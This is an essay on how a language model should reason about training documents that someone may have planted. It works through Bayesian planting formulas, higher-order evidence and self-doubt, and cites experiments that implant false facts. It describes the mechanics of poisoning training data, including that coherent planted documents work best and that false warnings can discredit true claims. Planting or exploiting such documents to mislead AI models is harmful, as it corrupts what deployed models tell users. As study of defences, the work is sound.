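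For ten documents and *q* = 0.01, the ratio is about 36 and the model's confidence should be 0.97. For *q* = 0.1, the ratio is about 4 and the confidence should be 0.81. The 0.81 follows from the probability of planting, which rises from 10% to 39% once the model takes the ten matching documents into account. There is a 61% chance that nobody planted the documents, in which case *p* is almost certainly true, and a 39% chance that somebody did, in which case the probability of *p* is back at one half.

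With a hundred matching documents and *q* = 0.1, confidence in *p* falls to 0.50, the same as it would be with no documents. Even if *p* is true, a hundred honest documents that are each right 90% of the time will all agree only about once in 38,000 times, whereas planted documents always agree. The agreement is therefore overwhelming evidence of planting, and planted documents provide no information about the toll.

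Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They used an experiment in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the line-up was flawed, for example because the suspect stood out, so that each witness would choose him with probability 0.9 whether or not he was guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in his guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is flawed, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

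Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted any defendant they unanimously found guilty. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half. The exact numbers depend on invented failure rates, but the general pattern holds even when the failure rate is small.

Unanimity is a warning sign only where honest sources would be expected to disagree, such as on disputed or badly recorded matters. A hundred documents giving Paris as the capital of France are no reason for suspicion. If honest documents are right 99.9% of the time, a hundred of them will all be right about nine times in ten, and the same formula with *q* = 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.90. For Paris, *q* should also be far smaller than 0.1.

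Some disagreement among the documents can even raise confidence in *p*. If nine of the ten contain *p* and one contradicts it, that rules out the simple planting story, in which all ten are planted and contain *p*. The odds in favour of *p* are then 43 million to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 when all ten agree. This result is unreliable, because a planter who knew about it would include a few dissenting documents. Suppose that planted documents contain *p* 90% of the time, as honest ones do when *p* is true. Agreement is then no evidence about planting, and with *q* = 0.1 ten documents give a confidence of about 0.91 whether all of them agree or one dissents.

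More documents can't raise the model's confidence above that 0.91. The top line of the formula can't exceed 1 and the bottom line can't fall below *q*, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*q*. If the odds start even, a 10% chance of planting limits confidence to about 0.91, and a 1% chance limits it to about 0.99. Gunn and colleagues find a similar limit in cryptography, where software repeats a test on a number to check that it is prime. Each repetition makes a mistake less likely, but the total risk can't fall below the chance that a memory error has broken the test.

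### Planted falsehoods

The calculation so far assumes that the planter is as likely to plant *p* when it is true as when it is false. But people have more reason to plant falsehoods, since a true claim often spreads without help. Suppose the chance of planting *p* is 0.15 if *p* is false and 0.05 if it is true. The ratio becomes (0.95 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.15). Evidence of planting now counts against *p* as well as removing support for it. Ten matching documents give a confidence of 0.72. From 22 documents on, agreement makes *p* less likely than it was at the start, and a hundred documents give a confidence of 0.25.

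The table gives the model's confidence in *p* when every document contains it.

| Matching documents | No planting | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.15 if *p* is false, 0.05 if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
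| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The adjustment can go the other way. A museum that floods the web with accurate pages about its own collection is also planting documents. If planters chose truths three times as often as falsehoods, a hundred matching documents would leave *p* at 0.75. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar case in which a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Some potters added a substance that spoils the test. If 80% of the pots containing it are British, a long run of "British" results leaves the probability of a British origin at 0.8, because the results show only that the pot probably contains the substance.

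If the model learns for certain that somebody planted all its documents, and has no idea whether planters prefer truths or falsehoods, then *q* is 1, the ratio is 1, and its confidence returns to the prior. The prior is one half for *p* but only about one in a hundred for the exact year 1783, so a model should not default to 50% when a belief loses its support.

### The share of synthetic text and the chance of coordination

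Ten matching documents give odds of more than 300,000 to 1 with 30% noise, but only about 36 to 1 with no noise and a 1% chance that somebody planted all ten. So the share of synthetic text in the whole corpus matters much less than the chance that one person or process produced everything on the topic. Twelve planted documents can be all that a corpus contains on an obscure subject, yet they add almost nothing to the synthetic share of a corpus with billions of pages.

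A report that a quarter of web pages contain AI writing is therefore stronger evidence of noise than of coordination. It should modestly lower a model's confidence in claims that rest on one or two pages and barely change its confidence in claims that rest on many independent ones. By contrast, news that a company has been planting claims about its competitors should lower the model's confidence in a whole group of claims, including some that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

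The philosopher Don Fallis has used a similar idea to explain the harm that deepfakes do. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains his argument with an example about snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and predators can recognise them by their colours. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colours, so where both kinds live, the pattern carries less information about venom. The amount of information depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have the pattern and how likely a harmless one is. These are the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, and mimics raise the second. Deepfakes likewise reduce the information that video carries, by making it more probable that a video will show an event that never happened.

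On Fallis's account, genuine videos also lose value, since viewers can't tell them from fakes. Harris goes further and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge even if none exist, as long as it is probable that some do. Similarly, the calculation for planting uses only the probability of planting, so a model may be right to lower its confidence in a true claim it learned from honest historians.

Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies to Fallis that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still be a negligible threat. Whether the threat is negligible depends on how rare false videos were to begin with. If a kind of evidence turns up 90% of the time when a claim is true and 0.1% of the time when it is false, doubling the second figure cuts the ratio from 900 to 450. Someone who started at even odds would still end up more than 99% confident. The same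 doubling lowers confidence far more where errors were already common, as they probably are for small-town history.

### What agreement reveals about a source

Agreement lowers trust in the witnesses in the line-up example, but in other models it raises trust. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, imagine a source that is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. Someone who receives its reports must judge both the claim and the source at the same time.

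Suppose a claim has a 0.5 probability of being true, its source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable source answers at random, reporting "yes" half the time. One "yes" raises the probability of the claim to 0.75 and leaves trust in the source unchanged. A second "yes" to the same question raises the probability of the claim to 0.83. It also raises trust in the source to 0.67, because a random source is less likely than a reliable one to report "yes" twice.

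The two results conflict only because they assume different kinds of bad source. A coin-flipper rarely gives the same answer many times in a row, so agreement among documents suggests that their source is reliable. But agreement suggests planting if the bad source is a planter, which always repeats the same claim. A model can't tell whether a hundred matching documents should raise its confidence without some idea of which kind of bad source might have produced them.

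Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report can lower confidence. Suppose a model is estimating whether Harnwick was once a rich port. Of rich ports, 40% had a custom house and 40% had a mint, while for other towns each figure was 10%. A travel site reports that Harnwick had a custom house. The site is equally likely to be reliable or to be the sort that answers "yes" to 90% of questions about what a town once had, whatever the truth. The first report raises the model's confidence that Harnwick was rich from 0.5 to 0.57. The site then reports that Harnwick also had a mint, and confidence falls to 0.54. A mint would be good evidence of wealth, but the second "yes" makes it more likely that the site is the sort that usually answers "yes".

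Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers and for leaving out degrees of independence. Both criticisms matter for training text, because planters are systematic and web pages on an obscure subject are often only partly independent. For example, two writers may use the same old guidebook, but one of them also visits the archive.

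### Undercutting a belief after the fact

All of these calculations start from the prior and work forward through the documents. A trained model usually can't do this, so when it is told about planting it has to start from its present confidence in *p*. Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism* (2009) that the standard rules for revising probabilities give the wrong answer in that case.

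His example, a jellybean that looks red in a room with red lighting, is much like Pollock's. The colour of the lighting becomes relevant to your confidence that the jellybean is red only after you look. The standard rules can't create this new connection if they directly raise the probability of "the jellybean is red".

The same thing can happen with the toll. Suppose a model gives *p* a probability of 0.5 and planting a probability of 0.1, and treats them as unrelated because modern planting has no effect on when an old toll ended. Something then raises *p* directly to 0.9. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, the probability of planting stays at 0.1 both given *p* and given not-*p*. The two claims therefore remain unrelated, and the model's confidence in *p* stays at 0.9 when it learns that somebody planted the documents.

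The calculation for planting avoids this result because the model updates on a different claim, that the documents contain *p*. With one document and *q* = 0.1, this raises the probability of *p* to 0.83. If the document turns out to be planted, the probability returns to 0.5, because the model has kept track of how probable *p* is if the document is planted and if it isn't.

Weisberg thinks this move only postpones the difficulty. You could retreat from "the jellybean is red" to "the jellybean looks red", but you might then learn from a neurology lab that you are a poor judge of how things look to you. Whatever claim you start from, something could undercut it. A model could likewise receive evidence that it is bad at judging what its training documents contained.

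Dmitri Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* offers a different rule. It suggests that an experience can give different evidence depending on which background theory is true. For example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She is 90% sure the lighting is normal, and before looking she thought red and green were equally likely. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, but if it is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour. Gallow's rule is to work out the new probability under each theory and then average, weighting each theory by its probability. Sabeen's confidence that the cube is red becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, her confidence returns to 0.5.

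She should not simply learn the sentence "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That would rule out a green cube in normal light and raise her probability for trick lighting from 10% to 18% for no good reason. Gallow shows that someone who updated this way would accept a pair of bets certain to lose money.

In its basic form, Gallow's rule never changes the probability of the background theories. It would leave the chance that the toll was planted at 10% after a hundred matching documents, even though their agreement is evidence of planting. Gallow adds a second step, which raises or lowers each theory's probability according to how well it predicted the evidence that is the same under all the theories. Here that evidence is that all hundred documents contain *p*. Planting predicted this much better than honest writing did, so its probability rises.

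Other philosophers think the standard rules need no replacement. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism*, argues that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) also traces the problem to an overly strong assumption about what stays fixed. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, gives the most detailed version of this reply. On his account, the look of an object changes your opinion about combinations of claims, such as "the bike is green and I am on a drug that distorts colours", so the link between colour and drug is already set before Jeffrey's rule is applied. Weisberg objects that this leaves the rule with little to do, since something else has already determined how the evidence bears on the belief. Miller replies that no version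 of the rule explained how an experience should change a first opinion.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, questions whether confidence should fall at all in Weisberg's case. If only your confidence in a claim has changed, and you have no view about why, then news about the lighting gives you no reason to change it back, because for all you know the increase had nothing to do with your eyes. Huber uses probability to reach a view close to Sturgeon's view of the milk taster.

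Huber's point seems right for a model with no information about where its belief came from, but few models have so little. A model that knows it learned about Harnwick from text can guess from the obscurity of the subject that there wasn't much of it. It can then estimate what it would have believed with no documents and how many there were, and do the calculation for planting after the fact. This reconstruction could be badly wrong.

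### The least secure assumptions

Independence is probably the least secure assumption. The formula treats honest documents as independent sources, but documents on the web often copy one another. A model that counts a hundred copies as a hundred independent honest sources will be far too confident if it ignores planting. If it accounts for planting, it can instead be underconfident, because it mistakes reposts of one article for evidence of planting. For a hundred faithful copies of one honest article, the correct confidence is 0.90, but the planting formula with *q* = 0.1 gives 0.50.

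The other weak point is *q*, because nobody has measured how often people plant documents about small-town tolls. For a single topic, a model that is uncertain about *q* can use its average estimate in the formula and still get the right answer, provided that average is right. For ten matching documents, confidence is 0.997 if *q* is 0.001, 0.97 if it is 0.01 and 0.81 if it is 0.1. These figures are close enough that a rough guess at *q* is useful.

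With a hundred matching documents, the size of *q* hardly matters within that range, and the right level of confidence depends on whether planters prefer truths or falsehoods. It is 0.25 if they prefer falsehoods three to one and 0.75 if they prefer truths by the same ratio. A model may have some evidence about this preference if it knows who did the planting, since a propagandist is more likely than a museum to plant falsehoods. Without that knowledge, it has little reason to move far from its prior.

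## Whether doubt about one's own training should override the evidence

Training on planted documents could make a model reason badly as well as believe false things. A model that learns it was trained on such documents has to decide how far to trust its own judgment, even when it has good evidence.

Suppose a user shows a model the order that abolished Harnwick's toll and asks what year it was issued. The order is dated December in the 24th year of a reign that began in October 1760. The reign's first December was in 1760, so its 24th was in 1783, and the model answers "1783". The user then says that planted text in the training data makes this model get such dates wrong about half the time. The order is genuine and the arithmetic is right, but the model now has a reason to distrust its arithmetic.

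The order is first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. The user's warning is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether one's evidence or reasoning is any good. Philosophers disagree about whether a warning like this should change the answer when the reasoning was correct.

### The pilot and the drugged reasoner

In *Lucky to be rational* (2008), Adam Elga describes a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Elga thinks she should become much less sure of her calculation, even if the altitude hasn't affected her and she made no mistake.

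David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines taking part in a drug trial. The experimenters tell him that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get almost all such puzzles wrong without their noticing anything unusual. Christensen thinks he should lose much of his confidence even if he is immune. If the puzzle had been about the right dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to write the prescription without having someone else check it.

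This differs from ordinary undercutting, as in Pollock's example of the red lamp. Once you know about the lamp, you can reason as usual from all your evidence and find that the object's red look is no longer strong evidence that it is red. The drug doesn't change what the puzzle's premises support. They still guarantee that Ferdinand is not a bull, so to doubt this, Christensen has to set aside, or "bracket", a reason that is still good.

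The drug also gives a reason for doubt only to the person who took it. A friend who drank no coffee can hear about the drug and remain certain about Ferdinand, whereas the lamp gives everyone in the room the same reason for doubt. Likewise, the news that somebody planted the twelve Harnwick documents matters to anyone who relies on them. But if one model is bad at converting dates, that is no reason for the user, or a model with different training data, to doubt the conversion.

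Christensen finds a related difference in what a person can conclude in advance. A scientist can say on Sunday that if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is probably true, even if someone drugs her on Monday morning. But if she gets that result on Monday and learns that she was drugged, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. A faulty instrument creates no such mismatch, because she can already say on Sunday that its reading would mean little.

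De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that cross-examination mainly aims to defeat a witness's testimony with higher-order evidence. They describe four theories of how such evidence works: it may require people to set aside their reasons, break the link between those reasons and the conclusion, outweigh the reasons, or remove the competence needed to use them. They suggest that different cross-examinations fit different theories.

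### Whether correct reasoning should give way

On Christensen's view, your confidence should reflect how reliable you would expect to be, judged without relying on the reasoning in question. *Formulating Independence* gives the example of Alicia, who reasons correctly about some birthdays and is 99% confident in her conclusion. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 30% of people's confident answers to such problems wrong. She should drop to about 70%, treating her answer like a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. By the same reasoning, the model that converted the date should be about 50% confident that 1783 is correct.

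The best argument for this view is that ignoring the warning seems reckless. A pilot who flew passengers over the Pacific relying on that fuel calculation would be acting irresponsibly, which is hard to explain if she was entitled to be sure of the calculation.

The view doesn't require her to ignore everything connected with the calculation. Christensen describes a doctor, Freny, who uses one blood test result to rule out two diseases in a patient, the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. Freny then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical thinking. She should stay confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease but become less sure about the second. Similarly, a model warned about its date arithmetic can still trust its reading of the words in the order.

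The main difficulty is the bracketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a case in which the pilot's instruments and maps logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, and still do after she checks her altitude. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, she must believe that she has enough fuel, but the warning requires her to suspend judgment. Christensen accepts that the requirements conflict and that she can't meet both, though he thinks that lowering her confidence is the best response. Someone who always reasoned perfectly would also get further from the truth each time she heeded such a warning.

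Michael Titelbaum holds that correct reasoning still justifies its conclusion when the reasoner has grounds to doubt it. He argues that a person can't rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires, so the pilot would be making a mistake if she concluded that her evidence didn't support her answer. He starts from an assumption many of his opponents share, that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking it is unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. If the pilot's calculation justifies her belief, she can keep the belief and avoid akrasia only by rejecting the claim that it is unjustified.

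Titelbaum's view looks dogmatic and is hard to apply. A pilot short of oxygen feels as clear-headed as one who isn't, so neither can follow the advice to trust her reasoning if it was correct. A model warned about its arithmetic has the same problem.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that the pilot can rationally believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support the first belief. The gauges are evidence about the fuel and the altitude is evidence about her reasoning, so each belief fits the evidence about its own subject. Lasonen-Aarnio supports this by considering a rule that gives way to warnings, such as believing what the gauges support unless you have reason to think you are impaired. You could get evidence that you are bad at applying that exception, which would call for another exception, and so on. The exceptions either go on forever or end in a rule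 that no warning can defeat. If there has to be a rule like that, she sees little reason why it couldn't be the original rule of believing what the gauges support.

The problem with this view is that it permits someone to think "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show it." Someone who thinks this seems to be in a position to draw some very bad conclusions.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, suggests that words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so the correct answer to the question can vary with context. This may explain why each view has some appeal, but anyone training a model still has to choose one behavior.

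### Using a conclusion to dismiss the warning

Christensen's drugged reasoner could try to argue that he must be immune to the drug. It makes nearly everyone it affects get the puzzle wrong, he would say, but his answer follows from the premises, so it is right.

None of his premises assumes that he is immune, and his rules of logic are sound, so the argument isn't circular in the usual sense. But people the drug does affect could say the same about their wrong answers. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a conclusion to dismiss a warning about the reasoning that led to it. Sophie Horowitz argues that if Lasonen-Aarnio's view is right, the pilot could do this over many flights by checking each of her calculations against her own opinion of the answer, finding a perfect record, and concluding that altitude never affects her.

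A model could do much the same by converting 200 dates and then converting each one again to check it. If planted text had taught it a consistent mistake, it might score 200 out of 200 while getting half the dates wrong. Christensen's requirement of independence rules out this kind of check. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz argue that their own principle for matching confidence to higher-order evidence also rules it out.

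A model may still dismiss the warning if it has independent grounds. For example, if 198 of the model's 200 answers match a user's printed table of dates, the model has good evidence that the warning was wrong.

### When an AI agent criticises its own conclusion

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that an AI system can sometimes do better by keeping a conclusion it judges unjustified. In the main example, an AI agent examines the code of a widely used software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, though it hasn't found a particular mistake. This time the warning is misleading. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is vulnerable.

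A designer could prevent such conflicts with a rule, which Agolli calls the veto, that the agent must withdraw any conclusion it rejects in its self-assessment. The irrationality of akrasia isn't enough to justify the veto, because the agent could also end the conflict by dropping the criticism, as Titelbaum would recommend here.

There is a better argument for the veto, which Agolli takes from Lasonen-Aarnio. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks a belief can stay justified despite a misleading warning, but she criticises people who keep such beliefs for having a bad habit. Warnings from good evaluators are usually right, so people who ignore them will usually go wrong. It would be better still to heed only the accurate warnings, but that would require people to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice. The argument therefore works only if an agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading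 ones well enough to do better than always giving way.

Agolli thinks this premise may be false of AI agents, because the process that decides whether an agent keeps a conclusion may use information that the agent can't use when it assesses itself. Some experiments suggest this. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect a model's mistakes from its internal states. For one model and one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. In another experiment, the probability a model gave to its answer predicted whether it would change the answer after contrary advice.

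These experiments measured whether answers were correct, but Agolli's argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A lucky guess can be correct, and sound reasoning from misleading evidence can lead to a false conclusion. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured such a signal, or shown that one guides a model after a credible warning while remaining inaccessible to the model's self-assessment.

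The next step in the argument is an invented set of 1,000 cases in which an agent is warned that its reasoning is faulty. The warning is accurate in 900 cases and misleading in the other 100. The agent gains a point for keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion, loses a point for keeping a faulty one, and gets nothing for withdrawing one. An agent that always withdraws, as the veto requires, scores 0, and one that never withdraws scores −800. So if the agent cannot tell the cases apart, the veto is clearly better than never withdrawing.

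Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that appears in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 faulty ones, for a score of 50.

Agolli also gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the reasoning. The 1,000 cases then divide as follows.

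| What the agent does | What its self-assessment concludes | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Justified | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Withdraws it | Justified | 2 | 19 |
| Withdraws it | Unjustified | 3 | 836 |

Enforcing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion despite a negative self-assessment, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

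The agent's self-criticism is still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent can have a conclusion checked before reporting it, but loses 0.2 points each time. Of the conclusions it keeps and approves, 38 out of 39 are sound, so checking them isn't worth the lost points. Of those it keeps but criticises, 44 out of 101 are faulty, so checking them is worthwhile. Agolli therefore proposes that self-criticism should trigger checking, and should force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that forced withdrawals make the agent better at telling sound reasoning from faulty.

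Training an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not solve the problem, because the agent could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded instead of learning to reason better. Agolli contrasts the security case with an agent that decides somebody paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly doubts this conclusion when it assesses its own reasoning, and it should drop the conclusion. But the conflict between conclusion and self-assessment looks the same as in the security case.

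Agolli's example shows that the veto can do harm, but the result depends heavily on the strength of the signal. With these scores, following the signal is better than withdrawing everything only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in faulty ones, and Agolli makes it 19 times as likely. If it were present in half of the sound cases and a tenth of the faulty ones, the agent would score −40 by following it, which is worse than withdrawing everything. Withdrawing everything would also be better with the original signal if keeping a faulty conclusion lost three points instead of one. The benefit also comes from the information in the signal, not from the conflict. As Agolli says, an agent whose self-assessment could use the signal would keep the same conclusions without the conflict.

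The argument is weaker for planted facts than for faulty reasoning. Planted and honest documents raise the probability of "1783" in the same way, so a high probability is weak evidence that the documents were honest. A model with a credible warning about the Harnwick documents has little reason to keep its date unless something else in its internal states distinguishes planted documents from honest ones. Checking the date would be sensible in either case.

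### How far the doubt may spread

The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, and Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might hold his view only because he had gone to Oxford. Everything a model learned in training similarly depends on which text its developers happened to collect, so it needs some way to tell when that dependence is a reason for doubt.

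Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives an example in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half. You should become less confident. It would be bootstrapping to argue that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy works and you believe it does. One of the experimenters, by contrast, needn't change her mind, because she knows only that somebody might have influenced her in this way, which is true of anyone, and has no particular reason to think it happened.

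Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A more demanding principle says you should revise a belief whenever you lack good independent reason to think you are reliable. Roger White had argued that the demanding principle leads to general scepticism, since nobody can prove their own reliability without relying on some of their own beliefs. He inferred that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, because the less demanding principle avoids general scepticism and still rules out bootstrapping.

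On the modest principle, a model should lower its confidence about a subject if it learns that somebody probably planted the documents on it, but not merely because it can't prove that its training data was clean. A model may also learn that something went wrong without learning where. Suppose it holds a million beliefs and has good evidence that somebody implanted ten false ones, but no hint about which. Each belief has on average a one in 100,000 chance of being implanted, so the model's confidence in a belief it holds at 90% should barely change. Vavova also notes that people often can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them.

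Evidence that everything is in doubt is harder to handle. Vavova says that if you set aside all your beliefs, you have nothing left to judge whether you are likely to be wrong, so the modest principle gives no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that doubt comes in degrees. If total doubt can't be rational, it is unclear what to say about a warning that covers 90% of someone's beliefs. Christensen suggests that people may be entitled to some default trust in their own thinking. Evidence of unreliability then has to be strong enough to overcome that trust, and when most of a person's beliefs have been set aside, there may be little left to support such evidence. This seems a reasonable way to treat a model too, though nobody has worked out how much default trust a model deserves.

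### When the warning comes from the same text

A model may know about planted documents only from descriptions in its training text. If that text is unreliable, those descriptions may be too.

The claim that some training documents were planted is fairly safe to believe. If the document containing the claim was itself planted, the claim is true, so it can be false only through an honest mistake. But the claim is too general to cast doubt on any particular belief. Claims about how much of the text is planted, or on which subjects, could easily be wrong.

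Suppose that a model's training text on some subject is either sound, with 95% of its statements true, or spoiled, with only half of them true. The model initially assigns a 10% probability to the text being spoiled. It then reads a document from this text that says the text is spoiled. The chance of the document saying so is 5% if the text is sound and 50% if it is spoiled, so the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability that the text is spoiled rises to 53%.

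Bayes' rule considers the spoiled and sound cases together and gives a 53% chance that the text is spoiled. In a spoiled text, the document is no more reliable than a coin flip, but a sound text would rarely contain it, so its presence is still evidence that the text is spoiled. The model would go in a loop only if it kept changing its mind about the document and starting again. It would ignore the document because the text might be spoiled, return to 10%, and then find the document credible again because the text looked sound.

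The result depends on who spoiled the text. People who wanted to hide what they had done would seldom mention it. If a spoiled text would contain a document mentioning the spoiling only 5% of the time, the same rate as an unspoiled text, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should keep its probability that the text was spoiled at 10%.

People could also plant false warnings to discredit true claims. Suppose a document in the training data says that all twelve sources on Harnwick's toll are fabricated, and the model thinks this is as likely to be true as false. If the warning is true, confidence in 1783 should return to about 1%, and if it is false, confidence should stay at 90%, so the model should be about 46% confident, the average of the two. A model that believed every such warning would be easy to manipulate, since one document could cancel the effect of twelve honest ones.

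The problem is harder when the doubt is about the rule the model is following. The model may have learned from its training text that it ought to lower its confidence when it gets evidence of its own unreliability. If it then gets evidence against that rule, following the rule seems to require that it stop trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Elga exempts such basic rules from doubt. Christensen thinks the rule can still apply to people who have reason to doubt it, although they would then be following a rule they don't fully believe in. Christensen's reply is quite natural for a model, because training could give it the habit of adjusting its confidence whether or not it accepts any statement of the rule.

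### What the model can check

Sometimes, finding out about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023) argues that this worry is a reason to try to settle it. A check is more valuable the more independent it is of whatever may have gone wrong. Agolli similarly argues that an investigation should inspect the disputed step, not just repeat the method that produced it.

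A formal proof is probably the most independent check. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, and its result doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. It could confirm that Ferdinand is not a bull, given the premises. But it doesn't test the premises themselves, so it would also accept a valid argument from a planted premise. A proof also can't show when a town abolished a toll.

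The model can settle the date on the order by calculation. It could write a program to convert the date, but if planted text had taught it to add 24 to 1760, the program would probably repeat the mistake and give 1784. Listing the Decembers one by one from 1760 would be a better check, because it doesn't rely on the doubtful shortcut.

For most facts, the best check is a source outside the model, such as a photograph of the town's account book. A web search may help less than it seems to, because it may return copies of pages the model trained on.

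Coherence is the weakest of these checks. The date of Waterloo fits with many other facts a model has learned, such as the dates of Napoleon's exile and the treaties that followed, and a planter would have to alter all of them to make a false date fit. The date Harnwick's toll ended is connected to almost nothing else, so a false date would fit as well as the true one. A careful planter can also write documents that agree with one another, and experimenters have found that coherent planted documents are the most effective. Elga notes that some states of belief are coherent and stable, and look fine to whoever holds them, but are still unjustified.

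### Values that come from training

Values are harder to check than facts, since no archive or calculation can show that a model has the right ones. Elga discusses a similar problem about religious belief. In his example, Jill believes in God and her twin brother Jack doesn't. Their parents reveal that they gave one twin a treatment in infancy that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and gave the other a treatment with the opposite effect. They tossed a coin to decide which twin got which treatment.

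Elga thinks learning that a treatment has affected your thinking should lower your confidence if it suggests that you have broken your own standards of reasoning. If the treatment shaped the standards themselves, and you apply them correctly, he thinks you may stand by your considered judgment and count yourself lucky. He contrasts this with the senses. You can set aside how things look and correct for tinted glasses, but if you set aside all your considered judgments, you have nothing left to correct them with.

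Vavova is less permissive and argues that Cohen should have become less confident. Cohen had taken Oxford and Harvard to be equally good places to study philosophy, and at least one group of graduates had to be wrong. Vavova thinks this gave him positive reason to believe the mistake could be his. Elga objects that a similar argument relies on having no independent reason to think you were the lucky one, and that anyone who treats the lack of such a reason as grounds for doubt will end up doubting everything.

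A model's factual beliefs are more like Elga's perceptions, because the model can treat an answer such as "1783" as a product of training and assess how reliable that training was. Its basic values are more like Jill's considered judgments, because the model would use them to decide how to respond to any doubt.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document to train them. The constitution acknowledges that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and says that Anthropic therefore doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. If training would lead Claude to endorse the document whether it was good or bad, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If Claude objected to part of the document despite this training, the objection would be more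 informative.

Training produced Claude's values, but that doesn't show that they are bad, so it isn't a reason for Claude to give them up. Under its constitution, Claude should prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training may have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values without its knowing. This resembles Agolli's suggestion that self-doubt can have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes. A model can keep its values while accepting that people need to be able to check and correct what it does.

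## What models do with documents they can tell are synthetic or false

If a model learns that somebody planted all the documents behind one of its beliefs, it should lose most of its confidence in that belief. Researchers can test whether models do this by planting documents themselves and labelling them as fake. In experiments from October 2025, the labels had little effect unless the planted claim was absurd.

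### Implanting a false fact

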